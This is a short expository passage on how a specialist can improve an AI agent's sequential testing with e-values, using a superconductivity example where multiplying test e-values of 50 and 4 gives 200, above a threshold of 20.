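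A specialist can help most by reviewing the tests before anyone runs them. A physicist would add a test of whether the material expels a magnetic field, and might suggest repeating a measurement under different conditions, as Eulig did for explanations of detector data. The specialist can also remove a test after it has run, provided the decision doesn't depend on the result. If the resistance test had an e-value of 50 and the magnetic test had an e-value of 4, the product would be 200, above the threshold of 20. Without the resistance test, the product would be only 4, and the agent would have to keep testing.
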